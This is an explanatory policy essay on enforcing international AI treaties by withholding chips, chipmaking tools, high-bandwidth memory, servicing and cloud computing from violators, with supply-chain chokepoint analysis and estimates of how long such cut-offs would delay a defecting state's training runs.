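# Enforcing AI agreements by cutting off chips, computing and supplies

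## What enforcement by denial means and why it is proposed

Enforcement by denial upholds an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) by cutting off supplies to violators. When a state or company develops AI beyond the agreed limits, the others withhold what it needs to continue: specialised chips, the machines that make them, rented computing and perhaps electricity. No treaty of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted several since 2024, often with two precedents in mind: the rules that keep nuclear material from states that refuse inspection, and the US restrictions on chip sales to China, in place since October 2022.

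In a hypothetical case, the United States, China and most other states have agreed to train no AI system above a certain size. One member country owns 20,000 advanced AI chips and has ordered 180,000 more. It announces that it is leaving, keeps its chips and starts a training run far above the limit. Chipmakers in the remaining states cancel the order, suppliers stop delivering tools and parts to the country's chip factories, and foreign cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, close its accounts. Nobody bombs its data centres, and the 20,000 chips it already owns keep working.

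*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let any party withdraw, but only on twelve months' notice. During those months, the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The invented state has ignored that clause, and a real one might too. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb in 2006, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

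### Denial, punishment and force

Denial means withholding an input that a defector needs for the forbidden activity. A defector here is any violator, whether or not it signed the agreement. Punishment means imposing a penalty in some other area, such as a tariff on the defector's steel, a freeze on its foreign assets or a visa ban on its ministers. Force means seizing, disabling or destroying what the defector already has, through sabotage, ship boardings or airstrikes.

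Punishment has to change a government's mind, while denial can work on a government that hasn't changed its mind, because it still lacks the chips. A government that values a powerful AI above its steel exports will pay a tariff on them and carry on. The draft treaty makes much the same distinction. Its export controls on chips are in an article on production, while a later article lists economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans as steps to try before "Protective Actions", its term for cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes.

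Some measures are borderline cases of denial. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists three possible responses to a violation: revoking the licences chips need to run, triggering chips to deactivate themselves, and restricting trade. A chip that stops because nobody renewed its licence has lost an input, so this is denial, although the data centre's engineers will experience it much like sabotage. Sending a signal that permanently ruins the chip is force. Restricting trade in chips is denial, while restricting trade in steel is punishment. Usage in the field also varies. Scher and colleagues use "deterrence-by-denial" for the prospect that other states will disable a defector's chips, which is force by the definitions here.

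Denial is non-violent but still coercive, because it is meant to stop a government from doing what it has decided to do. It also harms people who had no part in that decision. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium (O'Keefe 2024, *Chips for Peace*), so a state that loses its supply loses it for hospitals and weather forecasts as well. Suppliers who can stop a training run can also use that power for other purposes, such as demanding a better trade deal. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, describes how states with jurisdiction over the central nodes of an economic network can cut off adversaries, and cites work that models how a dominant state coordinates such threats to extract concessions.

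### Strong enough to enforce, weak enough to dismiss

A body powerful enough to stop any AI race outright might also be impossible to remove. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers the most complete version, a single global project that carries out all the most advanced AI development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a coordinating authority of this reach a "singleton". It would end the race because nobody would be left to compete, but it could also make its own power permanent, and the paper concedes that this might be worse than the race. The same worry applies to an enforcement body with an army, or with an AI superior to everyone else's. Its founders can write a dismissal clause into its charter, but if the body refuses to go, they will already have given it the best means of enforcing that clause. The important property is therefore removability, the practical ability of those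 subject to an authority to dismiss it, replace it or end its powers against its will.

An authority that is easy to dismiss has the opposite defect, because a large state planning a violation would start by dismissing it or persuading an ally to block it. The governing council in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how sensible-looking rules can create this problem. The council begins with two members, the United States and China. Its proactive decisions need consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. These rules protect both founders from a council that runs out of control. On a plain reading, though, the council could not rule that China or the United States had broken the treaty without the violator's own vote, which would leave the other founder to act alone.

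Denial looks like a promising way to enforce AI agreements because it needs neither troops nor superior AI. It depends on suppliers in several countries refusing to ship. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The denial authority is the body or group of states that decides whom to supply and whom to refuse. It loses its power if the suppliers lose faith in it and start shipping again.

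Suppliers' freedom to stop cooperating with a bad authority is also a weakness, because they could abandon a good one for money or under pressure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, rates shared export controls as difficult to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. Binding the suppliers more tightly would help, but the group could then also refuse chips to a member merely for calling for a change of leadership.

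### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

The technical inputs to an AI system are data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". During training, a computer passes large amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The trained model is essentially a large file. Running it means giving it new inputs and collecting its answers. One copy runs on relatively few chips, but a popular model's users together consume far more compute than its training did.

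Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a low limit given their estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much to train. Chip speed is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed, would need about two years to reach the limit.

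The same rate gives a rough estimate of the cut-off's effect on the state in the invented case. If its 20,000 chips are H100s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the permitted size, takes six days, and cancelling the order for new chips makes no difference. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about nineteen months, when it would have taken two months with the other 180,000 chips. Large clusters lose some efficiency, so the real times would be longer. Denying new chips can therefore delay a very large project by well over a year without slowing a smaller one that is still prohibited.

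Compute is the input that others can most easily withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the reasons, though its co-authors include both O'Keefe and Belfield, so the three works are not independent. To use a chip, a developer must possess it or rent time on it, and whoever possesses it can disconnect the network or the power. A chip that is busy with one customer's work also cannot do another's at the same time. Data and algorithms have neither property. Once someone publishes or steals them, anyone can copy them easily, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" for the ease of excluding people from it, data and trained models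 "medium", and algorithms "low". These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them seems sound. Compute is also easier to withhold because a handful of firms dominate several stages of chip production.

Denial has to happen before training ends, because a finished model is a file and, like data, is easy to copy.

Cutting off chips also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because a given capability then takes less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a once harmless stock of chips would become dangerous without any new deliveries. They would therefore ban some AI research as well as large training runs. It is doubtful that governments could enforce a research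 ban, and cutting off chips would do little to help, since a few researchers with ordinary computers can make progress on algorithms.

### Three proposals

O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, wants the United States and its democratic allies to form a club whose members commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting those two efforts. States outside the club, and members expelled for non-compliance, would lose access to advanced AI chips and the inputs for making them, to large amounts of cloud computing, and to the weights of models that members consider high-risk. To join or rejoin, a state would have to accept all three commitments. Members would negotiate common standards, apply them at home and inspect one another. O'Keefe does not propose a world regulator with direct powers over companies, because he thinks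 an international body that states would trust with that job is out of reach for now.

O'Keefe acknowledges that a poorer state would keep the chips it had received as its share of the benefits if it later defected, so chips given as a reward for joining could help it leave. He also expects that the arrangement would be "seriously weakened" if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside.

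Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, models his Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material to states that have not accepted International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. An International AI Agency would set and monitor safeguards, and members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state not found compliant. Smaller quantities and ordinary chips would be exempt. A state that later complied could ask members to reassess it. These export restrictions are the last of the agreement's four phases, after a registry of chips, audits of who holds them, and security features built into the hardware.

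He expects critics to object that the scheme would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, divide the world into haves and have-nots as the nuclear treaty did, and antagonise China. To the last objection, he replies that American export controls already shut China out and offer no way back, whereas the agreement would offer one. This is a fair point about 2024, when he wrote. It shows that the scheme would be better than the controls it would replace, but leaves open whether China would accept it.

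He argues that denial is effective because chips are hard to stockpile, since each generation is soon out of date and a developer who cannot buy the next one falls behind. This is true for a developer who has to keep up with rivals, but not for one who only has to reach a fixed threshold, because an old chip still works as well as it did when new.

The difference matters most for the draft treaty, which was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for halting the development of AI much more intelligent than humans. O'Keefe and Belfield would let members keep training ever larger models under safety rules. The MIRI treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. To be supplied, states would have to join the treaty and accept its inspections. There would be a presumption against selling AI chips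 or chipmaking equipment to non-parties, and sales of other advanced chips to them would need authorisation. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips through the cloud, although Scher and colleagues would allow a ban on that too.

Even among members, any transfer of chipmaking equipment would require the consent of the whole council, a restriction that the other two proposals lack. The council would weigh the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. Sales of finished chips between members would normally go ahead, because a chip is useful for only a few years and a factory for much longer. The Protective Actions would back up these restrictions, so MIRI does not expect to rely on denial alone.

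Proposals that rely on denial are less common than one might expect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, including MIRI's. Three included export controls on AI chips, two included controls on chipmaking equipment, and only MIRI's restricted cloud access for non-parties. Of the 34 kinds of measures the paper catalogues, the largest group, with 15, is meant to stop the misuse of chips already under the agreement's control.

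### Three tests

Anyone who has to design or judge such a regime can put three questions to it.

Whether denial works in time depends on what the defector already owns, how large a training run it needs and how fast its algorithms improve. A cut-off that delays a project by nineteen months succeeds if the other states use that time, but a cut-off fails if the project needs only six more days to finish.

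Denial works only if suppliers keep refusing the defector while it offers more money, smuggles, retaliates or builds its own factories. Enforcers also have to know where the chips are, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

Another question is whether those who live under the denial authority could remove it. Scher and colleagues grant that their treaty's machinery could serve authoritarian ends, but reply that an unrestrained race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Even if that is right, it is a reason to prefer the treaty to the race, and does not show that anyone could dismiss the treaty's council. Designers have to consider removal at the same time as how quickly denial takes effect and how hard it is to evade. Chips that shut down without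 a fresh permit every month would take effect quickly and be hard to evade, but whoever issued the permits could shut down the chips of any member that tried to dismiss them.

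## Choosing which part of the chip supply chain to control

The state in the invented case lost its chip order, its deliveries of chipmaking tools and its cloud accounts together. A real denial authority would probably have to choose which inputs to refuse, because every refusal costs some supplier money and harms people who have broken no agreement. The AI chip supply chain has several chokepoints, stages with so few providers that a buyer they refuse has no near-term substitute. The inputs supplied at these stages are the most useful ones to refuse.

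### From lithography machine to accelerator

Chip factories build transistors on a silicon disc called a wafer, one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines then etch material away or add more. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's EUV machines, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

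The rest of the equipment comes from a slightly larger group. *Beyond Chips*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a US think tank, lists five main toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. In 2024 the United States accounted for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24% each. All other countries, including China, accounted for the remaining 11%.

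Engineers need specialised software to turn a circuit of billions of transistors into patterns that a factory can print. The American firms Synopsys and Cadence dominate this market together with Siemens EDA, a German-owned firm based in the United States. Design software is a weaker chokepoint than this concentration suggests, because it can be copied. A designer who loses a licence may be able to keep using an installed or pirated copy, though without the updates that newer manufacturing processes require.

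Nvidia designs most AI chips. Nvidia's chips provided 67% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google's 18% and Amazon's 11%, according to the American Action Forum. All three companies outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan. According to MIRI's commentary on the chip-production article of its treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

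The processor needs fast access to data, and it gets this from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, gives each maker's share of revenue in the second quarter of the year: 50% for SK Hynix and 33% for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18% for the American company Micron. (The rounded figures add up to 101%.)

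The last difficult step is advanced packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC dominates this step as well, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative with comparable scale or yield (the share of products that are usable). The finished package then goes onto a circuit board to make an accelerator, ready for a data centre.

### What each refusal would do

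Cutting off finished accelerators stops a state that imports them, but a state with its own chip factories can carry on unless it also lacks something the factories need. The delays and durations below are rough estimates based on how buyers use each input.

| Input | Number of suppliers | Time until the buyer feels it | Durability | Harm to bystanders | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Three large designers, one main manufacturer | Weeks to months | Until smuggling or home production fills the gap | Moderate: ordinary users of AI lose out too | Smuggled, home-made or rented chips |
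| High-bandwidth memory | Three | Months, once stocks run out | Probably a few years | Low: it goes mainly into AI chips | Grey-market memory, early Chinese output |
| Processor fabrication | One dominant | Months | Years | High if the refusal covers all advanced chips | Home factories with older machines |
| Advanced packaging | One dominant | Months | Years | Moderate | Smaller packaging firms |
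| New chipmaking tools | One for EUV, five main firms overall | A year or more | Many years | High: the factory would also make other chips | Older machines, home-built tools |
| Spare parts and servicing | Mostly the original toolmakers | Months, then steadily worse | Until home-made parts are good enough | High, for the same reason | Stockpiles, parts from broken machines |
| Design software | Three | At the next new design | Short, because copies survive | Moderate | Installed or pirated copies |
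| Cloud access | A few large firms, many small ones | Hours to days | Short, unless every provider refuses | Moderate: harmless work stops too | Another provider, owned chips |
| Electricity | Usually the local grid | At once | Until backup power starts | Low for one building, high for a district | On-site generators |

High-bandwidth memory looks like the best single item to withhold from a state that makes its own processors. Only two governments have to agree, the state would run short within months, and most other industries would hardly be affected. Cutting off cloud access or electricity works faster, but a defector can often move its work to its own chips, and foreigners seldom control its power grid.

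Refusing to supply finished AI chips is also fairly precise. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. MIRI's commentary adds that inspectors could easily tell them from smartphone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. Controls further up the chain lose that precision because a lithography machine can print phone processors as well as AI chips, so a country that cannot buy the machine loses both.

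A ban on chips still has to define which chips it covers, and designers can make chips that fall just below the limit. After the first US controls of October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips. The US Commerce Department judged that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank. A year later the government extended the controls to many more chips and tools. A denial authority would need the power to change such limits quickly, but that power would also let it suddenly cut off buyers who had been following the rules.

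### Chips or the factories that make them

Suppose the invented state can make 30,000 chips a year at home and has ordered machines that would double its output. Cancelling its import order deprives it of 180,000 chips within months. Refusing it the machines has no effect until they would have started production, perhaps two years later, and then deprives it of 30,000 chips a year, so the loss takes another six years to reach 180,000. A chip ban is therefore clearly stronger in the short run, and it would deprive a state that reordered 180,000 chips every year of even more.

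The case for controlling tools is that a mistaken sale does longer-lasting damage than it would with chips. MIRI's commentary argues that a chip sold to the wrong country is useful for only a few years, while a factory keeps producing chips. In the worst case, a country joins the treaty, builds a chip industry with the other members' machines and then withdraws. The council can't prevent this if it waits for the withdrawal before refusing any tools.

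An authority can therefore sell chips freely to members and stop when one of them breaks the agreement, but it has to restrict chipmaking tools in advance, while the buyer is still in good standing. This is why the MIRI treaty presumes approval for chip sales within member states but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. The drawback is that compliant members could not count on being allowed to build their own chip industries, and they might stay dependent on suppliers whose decisions they might want to overturn.

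Chipmaking tools are easier to track than chips because there are far fewer of them and each is very large. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced AI chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so in the coming years. But they warn that if algorithms improve until a violation needs much less compute, a defector could use simpler chips from a smaller factory, which it could build in secret. Controls on factories would then be much less useful, though tracking each new chip from the factory to the data centre would in principle still work.

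Refusing to supply chipmaking tools also requires agreement among at least the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, whose rules have not always been equally strict since 2022. According to the American Action Forum, the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would encourage allies to adopt similar restrictions and would widen American authority over certain foreign-made products that rely on US technology. It would also stop restricted buyers from using subsidiaries or front companies to get around the rules. Broader American authority would make the refusal more reliable but give the Netherlands and Japan less say.

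MIRI's commentary suggests stopping production of new AI chips altogether if monitoring the factories and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is workable because only a handful of factories, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers would have to stop. There would then be no new chips to divert to a defector, but everyone else would lose them too, even for uses the treaty allows.

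### Spare parts and servicing

A ban on new machines limits the growth of a defector's production but leaves its installed machines running. Those machines still need replacement parts, software updates and engineers who know how to adjust them, mostly from the company that built them. Suppliers can reduce the defector's existing production by withholding this support.

The effect is gradual. If a factory has 100 machines at its slowest step, and 3% of the working machines fail each month in ways that local engineers cannot repair, 69 are left after a year and 48 after two. Since the slowest step limits the whole factory, chip production falls by about the same proportion. The 3% rate is invented, and a real factory could lower it by stockpiling parts, stripping broken machines or copying the simpler components.

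A ban on exporting lithography machines does not automatically cover servicing them, so the authority also has to write separate rules for parts such as valves, for software updates and for visits from engineers. The US controls of October 2022 did this in part by restricting what American citizens and residents could do to support advanced Chinese chip factories.

A servicing ban would hurt many people it wasn't aimed at. A factory under the ban may also make chips for cars and medical equipment, and it may belong to a company from a supplier state. Samsung and SK Hynix, for example, both run memory plants in China (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). South Korea would be unlikely to welcome a ban that covered every plant in China. The authority could exempt the Korean-owned plants, but it would then have to make sure that their spare parts stayed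 there.

### Are chips easier to control than nuclear technology?

Belfield thinks so, because fewer companies make them. He writes that many stages of the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59. Dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, have both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses. The Group is an association of 48 exporting states, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

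If each supplier has a 95% chance of refusing a defector, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is 95% with one supplier, 86% with three, 74% with six and 5% with 59. Real suppliers are not independent, since companies in one country follow the same law. One disloyal supplier may also be too small to fill a large order, which matters more to a buyer of 100,000 chips than to a buyer of a few machine tools. Still, Belfield is right that a smaller group of suppliers is easier to hold together.

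Belfield's evidence for the nuclear figure is harder to assess. He attributes it to "Doyle 2019", which is missing from his list of references. The figure also covers only dual-use goods, for which the Group has looser guidelines that governments use to judge the risk that a buyer will misuse an item. The Group sets conditions of supply for specifically nuclear exports, and extra conditions for uranium enrichment equipment, such as the buyer's acceptance of a stricter inspection agreement called an Additional Protocol. Belfield's scheme resembles these tighter rules, because a state that failed inspection could not import large quantities of advanced chips. The makers of enrichment equipment would therefore be the better comparison, but he does not count them.

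The location of suppliers matters as well as their number. A fourth maker of high-bandwidth memory in Japan would give the authority one more supplier to persuade, but one in the defector's own country would give the defector a source that no foreign government could cut off. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the concentration of the supply chain seemed unlikely to change for the foreseeable future and that, by most assessments, self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away", a forecast now being tested in China.

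### What China can make for itself

Chinese companies announce more than they produce, and some of what they produce cannot compete with foreign products on cost and performance. A denial authority should care most about actual output, because a government determined to train a forbidden system can pay for expensive, mediocre chips if it can get enough of them.

Accelerators are the furthest advanced. Huawei says its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, and promises a new generation every year until 2029. The chip designer MetaX says its C600 is in mass production on a wholly domestic process. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports these companies' own claims in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with a patriotic interest in them.

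Shipments are better evidence. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China and Nvidia shipped 678,000, according to the research firm IDC, cited in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44% in a year, and its market share was down to 34%. If that share counts units, the whole market was about 2 million accelerators and Huawei had 29% of it. In the same article, TrendForce, another research firm, forecasts 5 million high-end AI chips for all of 2026. That would require about 3 million in the second half, so either sales are accelerating sharply or the two firms count different products.

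Even the shipment figures overstate China's independence, because a Huawei accelerator may contain foreign memory. They also count all accelerators equally, regardless of their computing power. Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips provided 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, leaving at most 4% for Huawei and everyone else. Huawei's strong sales at home don't prove that its chips are competitive, since US controls keep many of Nvidia's chips out of the Chinese market.

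Memory is the tighter constraint. Huawei says its Ascend 950 series uses two kinds of high-bandwidth memory of its own, but has not disclosed who makes them or where. As of late November 2026, Downing found no Chinese company producing such memory in volume. The closest is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of conventional memory, with 10% of global revenue. In October it was planning to start limited production of HBM3E within two months. HBM3E brought in most of the industry's revenue in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes early production as under way and mass production as possible in 2027.

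CXMT's product is well behind its rivals'. The Standard cites unnamed sources who put its yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units to get the same number of good ones. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and Samsung is already selling the next generation, HBM4. But CXMT can afford a lot of waste. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17.8 billion, seven times that of a year earlier, and Chinese chipmakers have few other suppliers.

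Many of them buy foreign memory through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. In September 2026 Chinese companies were asking 20% to 50% more for AI chips than two months earlier, according to a Reuters report relayed in CNews' Russian-language article *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Huawei's Ascend 950DT now costs over 250,000 yuan, about $37,000. Export controls do not explain the whole increase, because memory is scarce everywhere. But the episode supports targeting memory, because it shows that a shortage raises accelerator prices within months. It also shows that when three companies refuse to sell, their products can still arrive through middlemen.

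China is weakest in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which generated the right light but had not yet made working chips. Turning a prototype into a machine that runs reliably in a factory takes years, and ASML took decades to develop its own. For now China makes no competitive EUV machines. Chinese companies do make lithography machines for older kinds of chip, and Chinese factories can produce fairly advanced processors with imported machines of the generation before EUV by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and wastes more chips. These factories need to keep their imported machines in good repair, so refusing them parts and servicing would affect them more than another ban on EUV.

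## Calculating how soon a cut-off would bite

Refusing to supply a defector with memory, machines or spare parts limits how many chips it can add, but the chips it already owns may be enough for its project. Estimating the resulting delay takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but some of the inputs are uncertain by a factor of two or more, which is enough to change the estimate from ten years to three and a half.

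### The stock of chips

The calculation has two steps:

Next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + home production + leakage

Effective compute = stock × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the cut-off

Leakage means chips that reach the defector despite the ban, mostly through smugglers. Effective compute measures what a stock of chips can achieve rather than how many operations it performs. If a better algorithm lets a developer train the same model with half the operations, the developer's effective compute doubles without any new chips.

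The invented state has 20,000 chips and factories that make 30,000 a year. If smugglers bring in another 5,000 a year, and a fifth of the stock breaks down or becomes too costly to run each year, the state will have 51,000 chips after one year and about 96,000 after three. Growth slows because a larger stock loses more chips each year, and it stops at 175,000, when retirements equal the 35,000 arrivals. If the suppliers had delivered the order for 180,000 chips, the state would have had 226,000 after the first year. The cut-off therefore caps the state's computing power but doesn't reduce it. To shrink the stock, the other states would have to stop the home factories as well.

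Leakage and home production both matter in practice. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The institute also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The assumed retirement rate of a fifth is probably too high, so a cut-off would probably take longer to bite than calculated. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, earlier generations of chips were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years. As of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on chips of the H100's generation, although Nvidia was already selling the next one. Companies replace working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity. A state that couldn't buy newer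 chips would probably run its old ones until they failed.

### How long one training run takes

The length of a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the chips complete each second. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Chips in a large cluster run slower than this because they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If they achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s complete 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and a run of 10²⁷ operations takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. With a million H100s, it takes about 29 days.

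A million H100-equivalents is a realistic number for a large country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, so the Chinese share was roughly a million. Many companies own those chips, and the Chinese government would have to requisition and connect them before using them for a single run. The five largest American owners held 71% of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Refusing new chips would therefore be weakest against the United States, even if the other suppliers were willing to try.

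A cut-off barely lengthens such runs, so other states have the 290 days to take other measures, such as disabling or disconnecting the chips.

Results also depend on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which developers can use for much of the work. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 2.5 times the figure used here. At their rate, the 290-day run takes 116 days. The nineteen months that the invented state's original 20,000 chips would need for 10²⁷ FLOP are based on this faster rate. At the slower one, they would need four years. An authority that plans around four years could find that the run has finished before half that time has passed.

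### Better algorithms on fewer chips

Now suppose the cut-off is complete. A country with 100,000 H100s gets no new chips and loses a fifth of its remaining stock each year, so after three years it has 51,200. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, each remaining chip then provides 27 times as much effective compute as at the start. The country has about half its chips left but almost 14 times its original effective compute (0.512 × 27 ≈ 13.8).

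Slower gains change the result a great deal. The last column of the table gives the time needed to train a model as capable as the one that took 290 days at the start, ignoring chips lost during the run.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after one year | Effective compute after three years | Days to repeat the 290-day run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 565 |
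| 1.25 times | 1.0 | 1.0 | 290 |
| 1.5 times | 1.2 | 1.7 | 167 |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 4.1 | 71 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 14 | 21 |
| 6 times | 4.8 | 111 | 3 |

A 25% annual improvement offsets the loss of a fifth of the chips each year. If progress is faster, the defector grows stronger every year, even under a perfect embargo.

Denial works better against a project that is too large for the existing stock of chips. The 100,000 chips complete about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in their first year, and their annual output then falls by a fifth each year, so the total never gets much beyond 6 × 10²⁷. A complete cut-off would therefore permanently prevent a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, unless the country had better algorithms.

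If efficiency tripled each year, the same country could spend two and a half years on research and then one year training an equally capable model on the chips it had left, finishing three and a half years after the cut-off. If efficiency grew by only 50% each year, its best plan would take about ten years. The same supplies are withheld in both cases, so slower research accounts for all of the extra six and a half years. This strengthens MIRI's case for restricting research as well as chips, although restrictions on research would be hard to enforce.

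### Estimates of algorithmic progress

MIRI's threefold figure comes from historical trends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), relying on a 2024 study, gives a range of two to six times a year. At those rates, the country in the example would have between 4 and 111 times its original effective compute after three years.

More recent work has not narrowed the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that matched the capabilities of earlier ones with less training compute. Its estimates of the yearly reduction run from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because there are so few data points, and the wide spread supports that warning. The median is a reason to take fast progress seriously, but it is too uncertain to base a treaty on.

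All these figures describe progress in a world where thousands of researchers read one another's papers and have growing amounts of compute for experiments. An isolated defector would lose some of that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests why the loss could matter. It estimates that the algorithmic advances it examined multiplied efficiency by about 3,360 in total. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute came from replacing an older type of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains also depended on scale. In very small training runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations the paper tested produced a combined gain of only about eightfold.

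If progress comes mainly from a few large changes, a defector that neither invents the next one nor hears about it could fall well below the threefold trend. It would also have fewer chips for testing ideas, and might gain less from the ideas it had. But a country that did make such a discovery could progress faster than any forecast. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by 7.2 times, about two years of ordinary progress, and worry that another such advance would come with little warning.

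A defector's isolation depends partly on what other states do. Under Belfield's agreement, a country without new chips could still read whatever the members published. Under MIRI's treaty, the members would stop the relevant research, so the defector would have to rely on its own scientists and on papers already public. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the necessary skills, and a small country may have very few of them. No one has measured how fast an isolated state would progress. Twofold a year seems a reasonable guess for a large state, but planning for at least threefold is safer, because one unexpected discovery could make up for several years of isolation.

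### Slowing a rival or enforcing a halt

Belfield and MIRI disagree about how much an existing stock of chips matters. Belfield's argument against stockpiling is that chips go out of date "in a matter of years or even months". IFP's evidence that chips are used for four years to train the most advanced models suggests that "months" is an exaggeration, but Belfield is right that an old stock loses value in a race.

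A country cut off from new chips falls behind quickly as everyone else's stock grows. The computing power of the chips added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will be almost 16 times larger in three years. A cut-off country that starts with 5% of the world's compute and loses a fifth of its chips each year will then have less than 0.2%. Better algorithms won't help it catch up if its rivals have them too. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Epoch AI reports, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, about twice what all Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025.

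Scher and colleagues consider the objection that new chips will soon make the old ones insignificant, so there is no need to track the old ones down. They reply that the risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not only from their share of the total. Under their treaty, the defector's rivals would stop advancing, and the ageing stock that had become almost irrelevant in the race would be worth 14 times as much as at the start.

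Each position is correct for a different kind of agreement. If the aim is to keep a defector behind, slowing it may be enough, because the leaders move further ahead every month. Under a halt, slowing a defector only postpones the violation, and the delay is useful only if other states use it to stop the project by other means or to make advanced AI safe.

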